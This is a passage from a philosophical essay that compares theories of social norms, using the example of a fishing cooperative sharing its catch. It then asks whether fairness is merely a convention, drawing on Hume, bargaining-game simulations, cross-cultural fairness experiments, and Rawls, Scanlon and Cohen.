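The results change if 20 fishers in 100 are enough. Then there is a norm in D, because 20 fishers accept the rule and everyone knows it, and probably in C, where everyone correctly believes that at least 20 do. B is harder to judge because the fishers there correctly believe that a significant proportion accept the rule, but they infer this from the false belief that 80 do, so it is doubtful that they know it. With a threshold this low, a cooperative could also have a norm of equal shares and a norm of shares by seniority at once, if each had 20 supporters whom everyone knew about. It seems better to read "a significant proportion" as a majority in a case like this.

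### Commitments, practices and patterns of behaviour

In Henderson's terms, these accounts are individualistic, because they hold that a group accepts a rule when certain things are true of enough of its members. On a holistic account, acceptance requires a fact about the group as a whole that doesn't reduce to facts about its members. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects to defining norms by individuals' attitudes and preferences, and takes Bicchieri's theory as his example.

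In Margaret Gilbert's holistic theory, a social convention is a principle that people jointly accept, meaning they are jointly committed to upholding it as a body. Roughly, people become jointly committed when each openly expresses to the others that she is ready to be, and all of them know this. They don't need to make an explicit agreement, since going along with the others in the right circumstances can be enough. Once they are committed, nobody can release herself on her own, and each has the standing to rebuke anyone who violates the principle.

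A person can be ready to commit to a rule without approving of it. A government minister, for example, can be jointly committed with her colleagues to a policy she argued against. So on Gilbert's view the fishers in B can have a norm of equal sharing, provided that they pool their fish to express this readiness and not just to keep out of trouble. There is no norm in C or D if the fishers never committed themselves. But if they once agreed to share and fell out of the habit without releasing each other from the agreement, the norm would still hold, and each of them could still complain that the others weren't sharing.

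Hart's combination of conformity, shared standards and criticism comes from *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he treated a social rule as a kind of practice. The critics must regard their criticism as justified, but only some members need to regard the behaviour as a standard for the whole group. Hart didn't require them to think the standard morally right. He held that people could accept a system of rules out of long-term self-interest, or because they wanted to do as others do. In B, therefore, the cooperative has a rule of equal sharing as long as the fishers pool their fish and criticise anyone who holds some back, because 20 of them really do regard sharing as a standard, even if the 80 doubters only pretend to. There is no rule in C or D, because nobody shares.

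Some philosophers want to leave psychology out of the definition of a norm almost entirely. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, think theorists start in the wrong place when they pick a mental capacity and then refuse to call anything a norm unless that capacity produced it. They start instead from "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community". People socially maintain a pattern if their reactions to one another, whether hostile or friendly, give them an incentive to conform. Most people open doors with their right hand, but nobody minds if someone uses the left, so this is not a norm. Queuing is a norm because people glare at anyone who pushes in.

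Many kinds of psychology could sustain such a pattern. Someone who stands still on an escalator while others walk may get jostled a few times and then start walking too, without any belief about what anyone thinks she ought to do. Guala similarly remarks that people who see a queue usually just join it. He thinks that they consider what others expect only when something unusual happens, and that beliefs about expectations play little part in ordinary compliance. In unusual situations, though, those beliefs could still bring people back to the norm, so they may help explain why it survives.

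Westra and Andrews want their definition to cover everything researchers have called social norms, even if it clashes with some intuitions. They count physical violence as a way of maintaining a pattern, so equal sharing would fit the definition even in a cooperative where a few armed members forced it on the rest. But a rule that has no effect on how people in the group behave doesn't fit, however many of them believe in it.

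### The four patterns compared

In the table, a significant proportion means a majority, and every fisher has the conditional preference described above. In A and B, the fishers commit themselves to each other by pooling their fish, and they criticise anyone who holds back. In C and D, they have made no commitment.

| Account | A: 80 accept, people think 80 do | B: 20 accept, people think 80 do | C: 80 accept, people think 20 do | D: 20 accept, people think 20 do |
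|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicchieri, 2006 definition | norm, followed | norm, followed | norm, not followed | norm, not followed |
| Bicchieri, 2014 definition | norm | norm | no norm | no norm |
| Brennan and colleagues | norm | no norm | no norm | no norm |
| Gilbert | norm | norm | no norm | no norm |
| Hart | norm | norm | no norm | no norm |
| Westra and Andrews | norm | norm | no norm | no norm |

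The accounts that put a norm in B do so for different reasons, but on all of them it doesn't matter that most of the fishers privately reject the rule. For Bicchieri, there is a norm because each fisher has the expectations, even though the normative one is false. The chapter includes a case much like B, in which all the members of a group believe that the others follow two rules and think that people ought to. Most of them dislike one of the rules and don't think anyone ought to follow it. Bicchieri calls both rules social norms, and describes the disliked one as a case of pluralistic ignorance. Hart would look to conformity and criticism, and Gilbert to what the fishers have openly committed themselves to.

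In C, most fishers think that everyone ought to share, but nobody shares. C therefore lacks the practice that Hart requires and the pattern that Westra and Andrews require. The fishers also lack the expectations that Bicchieri's 2014 definition requires. Brennan and colleagues don't require anyone to share, so on their account the fishers lack only the knowledge that most of them think everyone ought to.

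Suppose the fishers in C hold a secret ballot and announce that 80 of them voted for equal sharing. Brennan and colleagues hold that a norm comes into existence as soon as people believe the result, even if no one has yet pooled any fish. On Hart's account, there is no norm until most people are sharing. By Bicchieri's 2006 definition, the norm already existed before the ballot, which may lead people to follow it.

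In B, the ballot would show that 80 fishers oppose sharing. According to Brennan and colleagues, the fishers would learn that they never had a norm. Bicchieri's view is that they had one, and that announcing the result may destroy it.

### Secret codes and luxury goods

Brennan and colleagues use two more imaginary groups against Bicchieri's theory. One group, the Chastians, live by a strict sexual code, but many of them secretly would prefer to follow a much looser one if others did and expected them to. A definition based on conditional preferences would make the looser code the Chastians' norm, which seems wrong. The objection works against the 2006 definition, because that definition doesn't require the Chastians to have the expectations their preference depends on. It doesn't seem to work against the 2014 definition. No Chastian expects the others to follow the looser code, so by that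 definition it isn't their norm.

The other group, the Philanthropians, are meant to show that a norm can exist without any conditional preferences. Nearly all of them judge that people must give half their income to help feed the poor, and they disapprove of anyone who gives less. But they don't care what others do with their money, and they prefer to spend their own on luxuries, whatever anyone else does. Brennan and colleagues say the Philanthropians have a norm of giving. Henderson doubts that the example makes sense, because people who disapprove of those who don't give presumably do care, at least somewhat, what others do with their money.

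Gaus questions whether these examples are a good way to test a theory. The usual test is whether a definition fits the way English speakers use the word "norm". He sees no reason to suppose that the best model of norm-guided behaviour would match that usage, just as rational-choice models don't cover everything that people call rational. A model could miss some odd cases and still be good if it led to surprising predictions that turned out to be true.

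An experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, shows what he has in mind. A proposer chose one of three ways to divide $10 with another player, the responder, who could reject the offer. The proposer could offer an even split, or keep $8 and offer $2, or leave the choice between these to a coin toss. Most players thought that most others considered both the even split and the coin toss appropriate. The same people then played under three conditions:

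- When responders knew about the coin and could see whether the proposer had used it, proposers chose the coin more often than in the other conditions.
- When responders didn't know that the coin was available, proposers chose the even split considerably more often than the coin.
- When responders knew about the coin but couldn't tell whether the proposer had used it, the most common choice was to keep $8.

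The players' private opinions about what was fair presumably stayed much the same across conditions, while what responders could expect and check varied. The results are good evidence that many people's fair behaviour depends on what others expect of them. They don't show that the expectations are the norm, since Brennan and colleagues can accept that expectations affect behaviour and still define a norm differently.

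### Could nobody at all accept a norm?

In a variant of pattern B, none of the 100 fishers thinks people ought to share equally, but each believes that the other 99 do. They all pool their fish. If one of them kept her fish, the others would shun her, because each would think the rest expected this of them.

One reason to say the fishers have a norm is that a newcomer who learned "here we share equally" would know how to stay out of trouble, while one who thought she could keep her fish would soon find out she was wrong. Equal sharing is also the norm in force, since the fishers hold one another to it. Brennan and colleagues think the core function of norms is to make people accountable to one another. These fishers do hold one another accountable, though none of them has the attitude that Brennan and colleagues require. A person can also have the attitude without holding anyone accountable.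 Gaus, for example, says he disapproves of eating sushi but doesn't hold anyone accountable for it.

Brennan and colleagues could answer that this isn't real accountability. They define accountability in terms of a recognised right to determine how others ought to behave, and here nobody recognises such a right. Each fisher only thinks that the others do. On this view, the fishers all falsely believe that they have a norm, and this belief keeps them sharing, just as a false belief that a house is haunted can keep a village out of it.

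But a ghost that doesn't exist can't do anything to people who go into the house, whereas the neighbours really would shun a fisher who kept her catch. Bicchieri's comparison with the stock market may be better. If everyone believes that prices will collapse within a month, even for no good reason, people sell their shares and prices do collapse. The rule is more like this crash, because it is real even though the neighbours' approval of sharing is only imagined.

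Hart's account is less clear about this version of the case. He requires that at least some members look on the behaviour as a standard for the group. The fishers all publicly treat sharing as a standard, so whether they have a rule depends on whether someone can adopt a standard merely because she thinks others have.

An intermediate attitude makes the dispute narrower than it looks. Brennan and colleagues think people hold social norms partly because they take them to be existing practices. Their main example is that Oxford dons pass the port to the left, and a don may think he ought to do so simply because it is the custom. In the same way, a fisher could think equal sharing a foolish rule and wish the cooperative had chosen another, yet think it would be wrong to keep her fish while everyone else was sharing. She would still have a normative attitude in favour of following the rule. Bicchieri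 similarly says that people sometimes comply because they feel others have a right to expect it.

So "privately accepts equal sharing" could mean that a fisher thinks it is a good rule, or only that she thinks she ought to follow it while it is the rule. If most of the 80 doubters in B accept it in the weaker sense, Brennan and colleagues might find a norm there too. The real disagreement is about groups in which most people comply only because they fear what others would do or think.

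### Norms that people wish they didn't have

Merdes calls a norm unpopular if it harms the interests of most or all of the people subject to it and nobody outside the group forces it on them. A code of conduct that guards enforce on prisoners doesn't qualify, even if the prisoners hate it. But harsh treatment of prisoners would be an unpopular norm among guards if each guard was harsh because he thought the others approved, though most would privately prefer to be kinder. Merdes cites a 1981 study that found this kind of misperception among guards in American prisons.

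A norm can be bad for people even if they believe in it, but the dispute about unpopular norms is about rules that people privately reject. Bicchieri discusses communities in which families kill female relatives to restore the family's honour. In her model, every family would be better off if all of them gave up the practice, but a family that gave it up alone would do worst, because the others would ridicule and shun it. Brennan and colleagues would agree with Bicchieri that this is a norm if most people in the community think the killings are right and know that others do too. They would deny that it is a norm only if most people privately thought the killings were wrong.

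Merdes also considers two firms that both bribe officials. Each would prefer that neither did, but a firm that stopped alone would lose its contracts and eventually go out of business. He says one option is to deny that this is a norm, because the firms' expectations may not be of the right kind. That seems right if each firm only predicts that the other will bribe. In that case, neither firm thinks that anyone believes it ought to bribe, so there isn't a norm by Bicchieri's 2017 definition or by that of Brennan and colleagues. But if each firm's managers think that everyone else in the business regards a firm that won't pay as a cheat, the managers have normative expectations, and Bicchieri could call bribery a norm even if no one in the business really approves of it.

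The label makes some practical difference. A reformer who hears that a village has a norm of early marriage might try to persuade people that early marriage is wrong. If most of them already think so, it would be more useful to show them that their neighbours agree. This is a reason to be careful with the word "norm", but it doesn't show that rules people privately reject aren't norms. Villagers who break the rule still face disapproval, even if the people expressing it are only pretending. Bicchieri's use of the word is better for describing what the group holds its members to, while Brennan and colleagues' use is better for describing what the members would support if they knew each other's views.

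### Two meanings of "what people believe about the norm"

"What a group thinks" can refer to its members' beliefs about what others believe, or to their beliefs about whether a rule is the group's norm. How closely either kind of belief matches the norm depends on what a norm is.

If Bicchieri's 2014 definition is right, the norm closely matches second-order beliefs even when private opinions differ from both, as in B. A change in the fishers' private opinions would not affect whether the norm existed, as long as their expectations and conditional preferences stayed the same. But the norm is not identical to the second-order beliefs, because it also requires empirical expectations and conditional preferences. If everyone in a town thought the others believed one ought to give to beggars, but nobody expected anyone to give, there would be no norm of giving.

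On the account of Brennan and colleagues, a whole group can wrongly think that it has a norm, but not that it has none. In B, everyone thinks that most fishers accept the rule, yet there is no norm. The definition says that a norm exists only if a significant proportion of the members know that a significant proportion have the attitude, so a norm can't exist in a group where everyone thinks that hardly anyone has it. The fishers in C would be right to say that they have no norm of equal sharing, but they lack one only because they are wrong about each other's attitudes.

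On Bicchieri's account, people who know which rule they have to follow can still be wrong about why it holds. A doubter in B who thinks her neighbours share out of conviction might suppose that they would share regardless of what others expected. She would then mistake equal sharing for their moral norm, when for most of them, as for her, it is a social norm.

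## Whether fairness itself is a convention

When a winter fisher complains that equal sharing is unfair, she accepts that it is the norm in force but thinks it falls short of some other standard. Conventionalists about justice think that any such standard also comes from convention. The strictest conventionalists hold that fairness is nothing more than a group's settled rules, which would leave her no other standard to appeal to, but others don't go that far.

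### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), asks why people leave one another's possessions alone. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The goods that people can take from one another are scarce, and people are generous mainly to their family and friends.
2. Each person does better if everyone leaves other people's possessions alone than if everyone grabs what they can, and each is willing to hold back if the others do.
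3. So a rule about possessions can grow up gradually, as people learn from experience that they can rely on one another. Nobody has to promise anything, just as two men can row a boat together without exchanging promises.
4. Nothing is anyone's property until there is such a rule, so there is no justice or injustice before it either.
5. Once the rule exists, people come to think it virtuous to follow it and wrong to break it.

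Strict conventionalists add a sixth step:

6. There is nothing more to fairness than the rules that arise in this way.

Hume supports the first step by describing cases where goods are plentiful or people are generous. Nobody claims property in air, and husbands and wives stop distinguishing between "mine" and "thine". The fourth step is an early version of the idea that accepting a rule makes new facts possible. Hume says only that people had no property to violate before there was a rule, and doesn't conclude that they could do as they liked.

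Hume's explanation of the fifth step makes the sixth hard to reach. He thinks people first follow the rules out of self-interest, but come to approve of them because injustice harms others and people share the victims' uneasiness through sympathy. So they approve of a rule for what it does, not just because everyone follows it. In his later *Of Justice*, Hume says that public usefulness is the only source of justice and the only basis of its merit. A fisher could use that standard to argue that equal sharing serves the cooperative badly, but not by pointing to one bad evening, since Hume judges the whole system of rules. When a good man returns a fortune to a miser, the public loses, but Hume thinks it gains much more from a rule people can rely on.

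### Dividing 100 dollars

Hume was mainly explaining property. Later writers in his tradition used game theory to extend his argument to how people divide joint gains, which is closer to the fishers' problem. A standard model is a bargaining game devised by the mathematician John Nash. Ann and Bob each claim part of $100 without knowing the other's claim. If the claims add up to $100 or less, each gets what they claimed; otherwise, both get nothing.

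Suppose Ann expects Bob to claim $40. She should claim $60, because claiming less would get her less and claiming more would get her nothing. If Bob expects her to claim $60, he should claim $40. The same reasoning supports $50 and $50, $90 and $10, or any other two claims that add up to $100. Game theorists call a combination of choices an equilibrium if nobody could gain by changing only their own choice. If claims have to be in whole dollars, there are 101 equilibria that use up the whole $100, and one more in which both players claim all of it and get nothing.

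Two players dividing a sum of money can't work out which split to choose just from knowing that both are rational (Alexander and Skyrms 1999, *Bargaining with Neighbors*). They need a shared expectation. People in laboratories seem to have one, because they always split the money equally in this simple game, though not always in games where the players' positions differ. Conventionalists think fairness norms supply such expectations.

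Equal division isn't a convention by Lewis's definition, which requires people to rank the possible outcomes in roughly the same order. When Ann and Bob divide a sum of money, Ann would rather get $60 than $50, but Bob would rather she got $50. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf argues in *Strategic Justice* that justice is a body of special social conventions. According to UC Merced's summary of the book, he defines convention broadly enough to include cases where people's interests diverge.

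The economist Robert Sugden had made a similar case in 1986, in *The Economics of Rights, Cooperation and Welfare*. Sugden (2019), in *Peter Vanderschraaf, Strategic Justice*, says that the two books cover many of the same topics and draw on the same classic sources. His version of the fifth step doesn't depend on the public interest. If Ann is used to claiming $60 and Bob suddenly claims $50 instead of $40, they both get nothing, and Ann resents it. Sugden thinks resentment like this can turn a convention into a moral rule, even one that favours some people over others. This explains why people think it is wrong to break the rule, but they could still be mistaken.

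Ken Binmore comes closer to the sixth step. In *Natural Justice* (2005), he argues that fairness norms evolved because they let groups settle on one equilibrium without conflict. He thinks people everywhere judge what is fair by imagining themselves in one another's position, but that each culture has its own standard for comparing one person's gains with another's. He rejects the idea that any further moral truth underlies these norms.

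### How equal division could spread

Alexander and Skyrms simulated populations whose members imitate success. In one model, people meet strangers at random and divide ten dimes by the rules of Nash's game. Each person sticks to one claim, and claims that earn more than average become more common. They ran the model from 100,000 random starting points.

| How the population ended up | Number of runs |
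|---|---|
| everyone claims five dimes | 62,209 |
| some claim four, others six | 27,469 |
| some claim three, others seven | 8,801 |
| some claim two, others eight | 1,483 |
| some claim one, others nine | 38 |

A population can get stuck with a mixture of claims that gives people less, on average, than the five dimes each would get if everyone claimed five. In the stable mixture of fours and sixes, two thirds of people claim four dimes and one third claim six. Those who claim four always get four. Those who claim six get six in two meetings out of three and nothing in the third, so they also average four. Someone who claimed five would get five in two meetings out of three, an average of 3.33, so nobody would imitate her.

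The economist Peyton Young showed that if people occasionally choose at random, the population will spend nearly all its time at equal division in the long run. Alexander and Skyrms find this unsatisfying because reaching equal division could take extremely long. Claiming five beats claiming four only if more than 80% of people claim five or less, so in a population of 10,000 with the mixture of fours and sixes, 1,334 of the people who claim six would have to try five at the same time.

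They got a much stronger result when people played with their neighbours. They put 10,000 people on a square grid, where each person played with the eight around her and then copied the most successful neighbour if he had done better than she had. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, in about 16 rounds on average. When they kept the same imitation rule but gave everyone new, random "neighbours" each round, it took over in only 68%. Fixed neighbours help equal division because a cluster of people who claim five grows at its edges. Even the best-placed person claiming six at the edge earns only 30 dimes from his eight neighbours, while the people next to him who claim five earn 35.

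*Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* (2022) objects that Skyrms's earlier results look very different if the disposition to claim a certain share has a genetic basis, but this objection has less force against a model in which people learn by imitation. The more important limitation seems to be that the people in these models are all in the same position. Suppose families from the east shore of a bay always claim six dimes when they bargain with families from the west shore, who always claim four. Nobody can gain by being the only one to depart from this pattern, and no money goes to waste. So the models help explain why people in the same position divide things equally, but groups could also settle on conventions that treat people unequally.

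Alexander and Skyrms also don't derive their standard of fairness from what the population does. They base their judgment that the equal split is just on two principles they state at the beginning. A division isn't just if another would make everyone better off, and people in the same position should get the same. They treat the unequal mixtures as pitfalls, even though those mixtures are stable too. They add that little depends on their use of moral language, but without the two principles, the 62,209 runs that ended in equal division would just be one of several kinds of stable outcome.

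### Rival ideals of fairness

Societies differ a good deal in how people divide money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) had people play it in 15 small-scale societies. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26% on average, and almost nobody rejected an offer. The Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales together, offered 58%. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts a person under an obligation. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that no society in the study was purely selfish. A society's involvement in markets and its gains from cooperation predicted how people played, but their individual characteristics did not.

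What people offer doesn't directly reveal what they think is fair, because they may also want more for themselves. Almås and colleagues use a model that separates the two. Let X be the total, y the amount a person takes, m the amount she thinks is fair for her to have, and β the weight she gives to fairness. Leaving out any cost of moving money, she chooses y to maximise

y − β(y − m)²/(2X),

so she takes y = m + X/β. If X = 100, m = 50 and β = 10, she takes 60, although she thinks 50 is fair. Someone who thinks 60 is fair and cares enormously about fairness also takes about 60.

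The model also distinguishes three ideals of fairness. Suppose Ann fishes for six hours and lands 30 kg. Bob fishes for four hours and lands 70 kg, because he happened to draw a better spot.

- An egalitarian accepts no inequality from either effort or luck, so each gets 50 kg.
- A meritocrat accepts inequality that comes from effort but not from luck. She divides the fish by hours worked, so Ann gets 60 kg and Bob 40.
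- A libertarian accepts both kinds of inequality, so Ann keeps her 30 kg and Bob his 70.

To remove self-interest, later experiments asked spectators to divide money between two other people. The largest, *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), had more than 65,000 participants in 60 countries. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay* dates the fieldwork to 2018, and AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit* dates the study's publication in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* to September 2026.

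Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* describes an experiment in which one of two workers received a $6 bonus for an online task and the other received nothing. A spectator could keep this split, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided who got the bonus, and others that it had gone to the more productive worker. A third group was also told about a lottery, but half of any money they moved would be lost. On a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one worker gets everything), the inequality that spectators left averaged 0.366 for luck, 0.678 for merit, and 0.417 for luck when redistribution was costly. So spectators cared much more about the source of the inequality than about the cost of reducing it.

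Each spectator made only one choice, so the researchers couldn't tell which ideal any one person held and instead estimated how common each ideal was by comparing the groups. People who equalised even when merit had decided count as egalitarians, people who accepted inequality from luck count as libertarians, and the rest are meritocrats. Il Sole 24 Ore reports roughly 30% egalitarians, just under 20% libertarians, and about half meritocrats worldwide. Norwegian spectators left the least inequality and Chinese spectators the most, and libertarians were most common in China and India.

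Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accepted significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. The share of meritocrats was similar in the two countries, and the main difference was that the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians. These three types are a simplification. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk*, found that most respondents took intermediate positions and that fewer were strict egalitarians or libertarians.

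### What the differences can show

These experiments are mostly evidence about first-order beliefs. The spectators showed what they would do themselves, not what they thought others expected of them, so a country's average choice is not its norm in force. The results also make it harder to say that fairness in a country is whatever its people accept. All three ideals have supporters within Norway, so a conventionalist has to say whose acceptance counts. In one study there, most fifth-graders were egalitarians, while most students from the seventh grade on were meritocrats.

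Disagreement about fairness doesn't show that there is no right answer, since people have also disagreed about the age of the earth. Some disagreements about fairness may also come from different beliefs about facts. Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists behind the study, told Science Norway that people in some cultures don't believe in luck and see a meaning in every event. A spectator who thinks the lottery winner was meant to win might agree with a Norwegian that people should get what they deserve, and disagree only about whether the winner deserved it.

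The philosopher J.L. Mackie made a better argument from variation in his 1977 book *Ethics*. He thought people's ways of life explain their differing moral codes better than the idea that some societies see moral truths that others miss. Henrich's results fit this fairly well, since people who gain more from cooperation tend to share more. But people's way of life could also help them find out what is fair. For example, whale hunters might learn a lot about fair sharing because they depend on one another. Tungodden's team also can't tell from the cross-country data whether inequality leads people to accept it or their acceptance keeps it going.

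Universal agreement about fairness wouldn't refute the view that fairness is a convention. In Alexander and Skyrms's simulation, individuals on a grid only copy their successful neighbours, yet nearly every population ends up dividing goods equally.

### Sharing a view and relying on its being shared

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two ways a community can agree on a rule. In a concurrent morality, people hold the same view but don't count their agreement as an essential part of their reason for it. Most people who think lying is wrong, for example, would still think so if others stopped agreeing. In a conventional morality, people do count the agreement as an essential part of their reason. A man who takes off his hat in church, for example, probably thinks he should only because it is the custom.

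The fishers' support for equal sharing could be of either kind. One could ask each of them, "If the others all came to think that skippers should get double, would it still be wrong for a skipper to take double?" Fishers who answer yes don't treat the norm as a convention, even if all 100 of them agree on it. Dworkin thought that theories like Hart's, which explain people's talk of rules and duties by a shared practice, overlook this distinction. A vegetarian may say that people have a duty not to eat meat although she knows that hardly anyone accepts the rule.

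Psychologists using a method that Elliot Turiel developed have similarly asked children whether an act would be all right if there were no rule against it. Even preschool children tend to say that hitting another child or taking her things would still be wrong, though they are more relaxed about breaking rules of classroom order. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) found that adults don't always make this distinction so clearly. For example, more people accepted the whipping of sailors when they imagined it happening centuries ago, when it was common practice, than when they imagined it today. So people treat some acts as wrong regardless of the rules, but not every harmful act, and not in all circumstances.

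The spectator experiments offer some evidence about fairness in particular. In the lottery version, one worker won the bonus by the stated procedure, yet many spectators took part of it away. They evidently thought that following the procedure didn't make the result fair. But the experimenters had given them the power to change the result, so they may not have seen themselves as overriding a rule.

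A conventionalist can reply that people may be wrong about what makes their beliefs true, like the people who think God established their king. That is possible, but it weakens the conventionalist's case, because she can no longer say that she is only describing what people mean by "fair". She needs another argument for the sixth step.

### Cohen's argument that principles don't rest on facts

The political philosopher G.A. Cohen thought that no principle could rest on facts all the way down, which would rule out acceptance as the ultimate basis of fairness. He set out the argument in *Facts and Principles* (2003):

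1. Suppose some fact supports a principle.
2. There is then an explanation of why the fact supports it.
3. The explanation includes a more basic principle, which would still hold if the fact were otherwise.
4. If the more basic principle also rests on a fact, the same reasoning applies to it. This can't go on forever, so at the end there must be a principle that doesn't rest on any fact.

If the fact is that the fishers accept equal sharing, and the principle is that each of them ought to share equally, why would the fact support the principle? Perhaps it does because people shouldn't take advantage of others who keep to a rule expecting everyone to do so. This more basic principle doesn't depend on what the fishers have accepted. If a conventionalist says that it holds because the fishers accept it too, Cohen can ask why that acceptance matters.

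One reply uses Epstein's distinction between grounds and anchors. People's acceptance anchors the rule that makes a banknote money, with no need for a deeper rule about money, and perhaps it anchors norms of fairness in the same way. This explains well which norm is in force. But if someone asks whether she really ought to honour the note or share her fish, people's acceptance of the rule doesn't seem to settle the question without some principle about why that acceptance should matter to her.

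Another reply is that Cohen's argument is about how principles support one another and, as he said himself, doesn't settle whether they are objectively true. A conventionalist could agree that the chain ends in a principle that rests on no fact, and add that people just happen to hold it. But then she can't also tell the fishers that they ought to follow that principle because they accept it.

Cohen treated conventions as "rules of regulation", which people adopt for their effects, and distinguished these from principles of justice. The fishers might think that shares based on hours worked would be fairer, but adopt equal shares because nobody wants to keep a record of hours. Their rule would be sensible, but they would know that it isn't quite fair.

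### The reformer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), a community's prevailing norms can be more or less fair, and open to criticism. The winter fisher's complaint is an ordinary example of such criticism. But if fairness among the fishers consists only of their settled rules, she seems to be making the same sort of mistake as someone who denies that a genuine banknote is money. Her neighbours may disagree with her, but they don't think she has misunderstood the word "fair".

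Conventionalists can say that she is appealing to another convention. Perhaps the fishers already pay people by the hour for mending nets, and she wants them to apply the same idea to fishing. Many reformers argue this way, from standards their audience already holds. Conventionalists can also say that she is proposing a new convention, which she expects to suit everyone better once they adopt it.

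Neither answer covers every reformer. Suppose an early opponent of slavery lives in a society where no accepted norm condemns it. On the strict view, her claim that slavery is unjust is false by her society's norms until enough people agree with her. She would say it was true all along. A conventionalist today can call that society unjust by today's norms, but must admit that its defenders could call ours unjust by theirs, with equal standing. Reformers who propose a new rule also usually give the unfairness of the old one as their reason, so "unfair" has to mean more than "let's do this instead".

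### Agreements that nobody made

John Rawls and T.M. Scanlon both explain morality in terms of hypothetical rather than actual agreement. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls says that the principles of justice are those that free and equal people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. In the bay where east-shore families get $60 of every $100 and west-shore families get $40, someone behind the veil has an even chance of being born on either shore. She expects $50 on average, the same as under equal division, but she could end up with only $40. Rawls argues that people making such an important choice would protect themselves against the worst outcome, so they would choose equal division. They would accept inequality if it made the worst-off better off, say $70 for the east and $55 for the west. Some of Rawls's critics think people behind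 the veil should reason more like someone who cares only about the average and so is indifferent between equal division and the 60–40 split.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon tests a principle by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it as a basis for general agreement. People can accept a rule out of fear or habit, and reject one out of greed. So the fact that all 100 fishers accept equal sharing doesn't show that nobody could reasonably reject it.

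Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone. Even if Ann would have sold Bob her boat for $500 yesterday, he can't make her sell it for that today. The usual answer is that the hypothetical agreement is a way to identify reasons that apply to people anyway. If so, the agreement doesn't create fairness the way acceptance creates money.

Actual acceptance still matters on both theories. Rawls thinks that once institutions are just, people are entitled to what the public rules have led them to expect. Scanlon thinks there are often several principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that if a community generally accepts one of them, it is wrong to break it merely for one's own convenience. Suppose shares by weight and shares by hours both pass this test. If the fishers have adopted shares by weight, a fisher acts wrongly if she takes extra because she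 worked longer, though she wouldn't in a harbour that used shares by hours. But if the winter crews could reasonably reject shares by weight, since they work twice as long for the same fish, general acceptance doesn't make the rule fair to them.

### What a complete record would settle

An observer with a complete record of what the fishers believe, expect and criticise, and of when they would change their minds, could learn a great deal about which norm is in force, whatever the right definition of a norm is. How much the observer could learn about critical fairness depends on which view of it is right.

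| View | Can a norm that everyone accepts be unfair? | What else the observer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Strict conventionalism | only by the standard of some other accepted norm | nothing |
| Hume | yes, if it serves people badly | the effects of the rules |
| Rawls and Scanlon | yes, if people couldn't justify it to everyone under fair conditions | the interests and reasons of everyone affected |
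| Cohen | yes | principles that don't rest on any facts |

On Hume's view, the fishers could all be wrong about whether their norm is good, because they could all be wrong about its effects. On the strict view, Thomasson's proof would apply to critical fairness as well as to the norm in force, so the fishers couldn't be wrong about the conditions they accept as sufficient for fairness.

The best argument for the strict view is probably its simplicity. If bargaining, imitation and resentment explain why people believe what they do about fairness, there may be no need to suppose there is also a truth about fairness that those beliefs track. The argument has some force, but similar explanations exist for many other moral beliefs, such as that cruelty is wrong. A conventionalist who relies on it has to accept the same conclusion about cruelty or explain why fairness is different.

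## How a person's welfare differs from a shared norm

Someone who thinks fairness is only a convention can still accept that hunger isn't one. If equal sharing leaves a winter fisher with too little to eat, she goes hungry whatever the cooperative thinks of the rule. Her welfare, meaning how well her life is going for her, seems to be a different kind of fact from the norm her neighbours hold her to. Welfare also depends partly on minds, since much of what makes a life go well or badly happens in the mind of the person living it. The difference lies in whose attitudes each fact depends on, and in what way.

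### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it. They disagree about which fact explains the other. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes an action pious, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is already pious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how the philosopher Crispin Wright turned their dispute into a question about any quality F, thing x and person S. He starts from what he calls the Basic Equation:

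x is F if and only if S judges, under certain conditions, that x is F.

If a tile is square and red, people with normal eyesight who look at it in good light will usually judge that it is both. The tile would be square however it looked to anyone, so their judgement reflects its shape but doesn't determine it. But perhaps the tile is red because it looks red to such people in such light.

One test for the difference depends on how the "certain conditions" are described. If they mean "whatever it takes to judge correctly", the equation is trivially true of squareness as well as redness. Yates (2008) explains in *Response-Dependence* that one should instead describe the conditions independently, for example as good light, a plain view and statistically normal eyesight, and then ask whether people could know the equation is true just from understanding the concept. For squareness they couldn't,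 because only experience shows that normal eyes are reliable about shape. If they could for redness, that is some reason to think that people's best judgements determine what is red.

A property is response-dependent if a thing has it partly because of how suitable people judge it or react to it. The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989, for concepts such as red. On one theory, which Johnston explored, redness is simply the disposition to look red in suitable conditions. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, notes that if this is all redness is, it is unclear whether we can say, as we want to, that being red causes a tomato to look red. On Pettit's own theory, "red" may refer to an ordinary physical property, such as a way of reflecting light, and our reactions explain only why the word refers to that property rather than another.

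Pettit's distinction is useful for thinking about welfare. English speakers' reactions may explain why the word "thriving" refers to one condition rather than another, but it doesn't follow that a group's opinion settles whether a particular person is in that condition.

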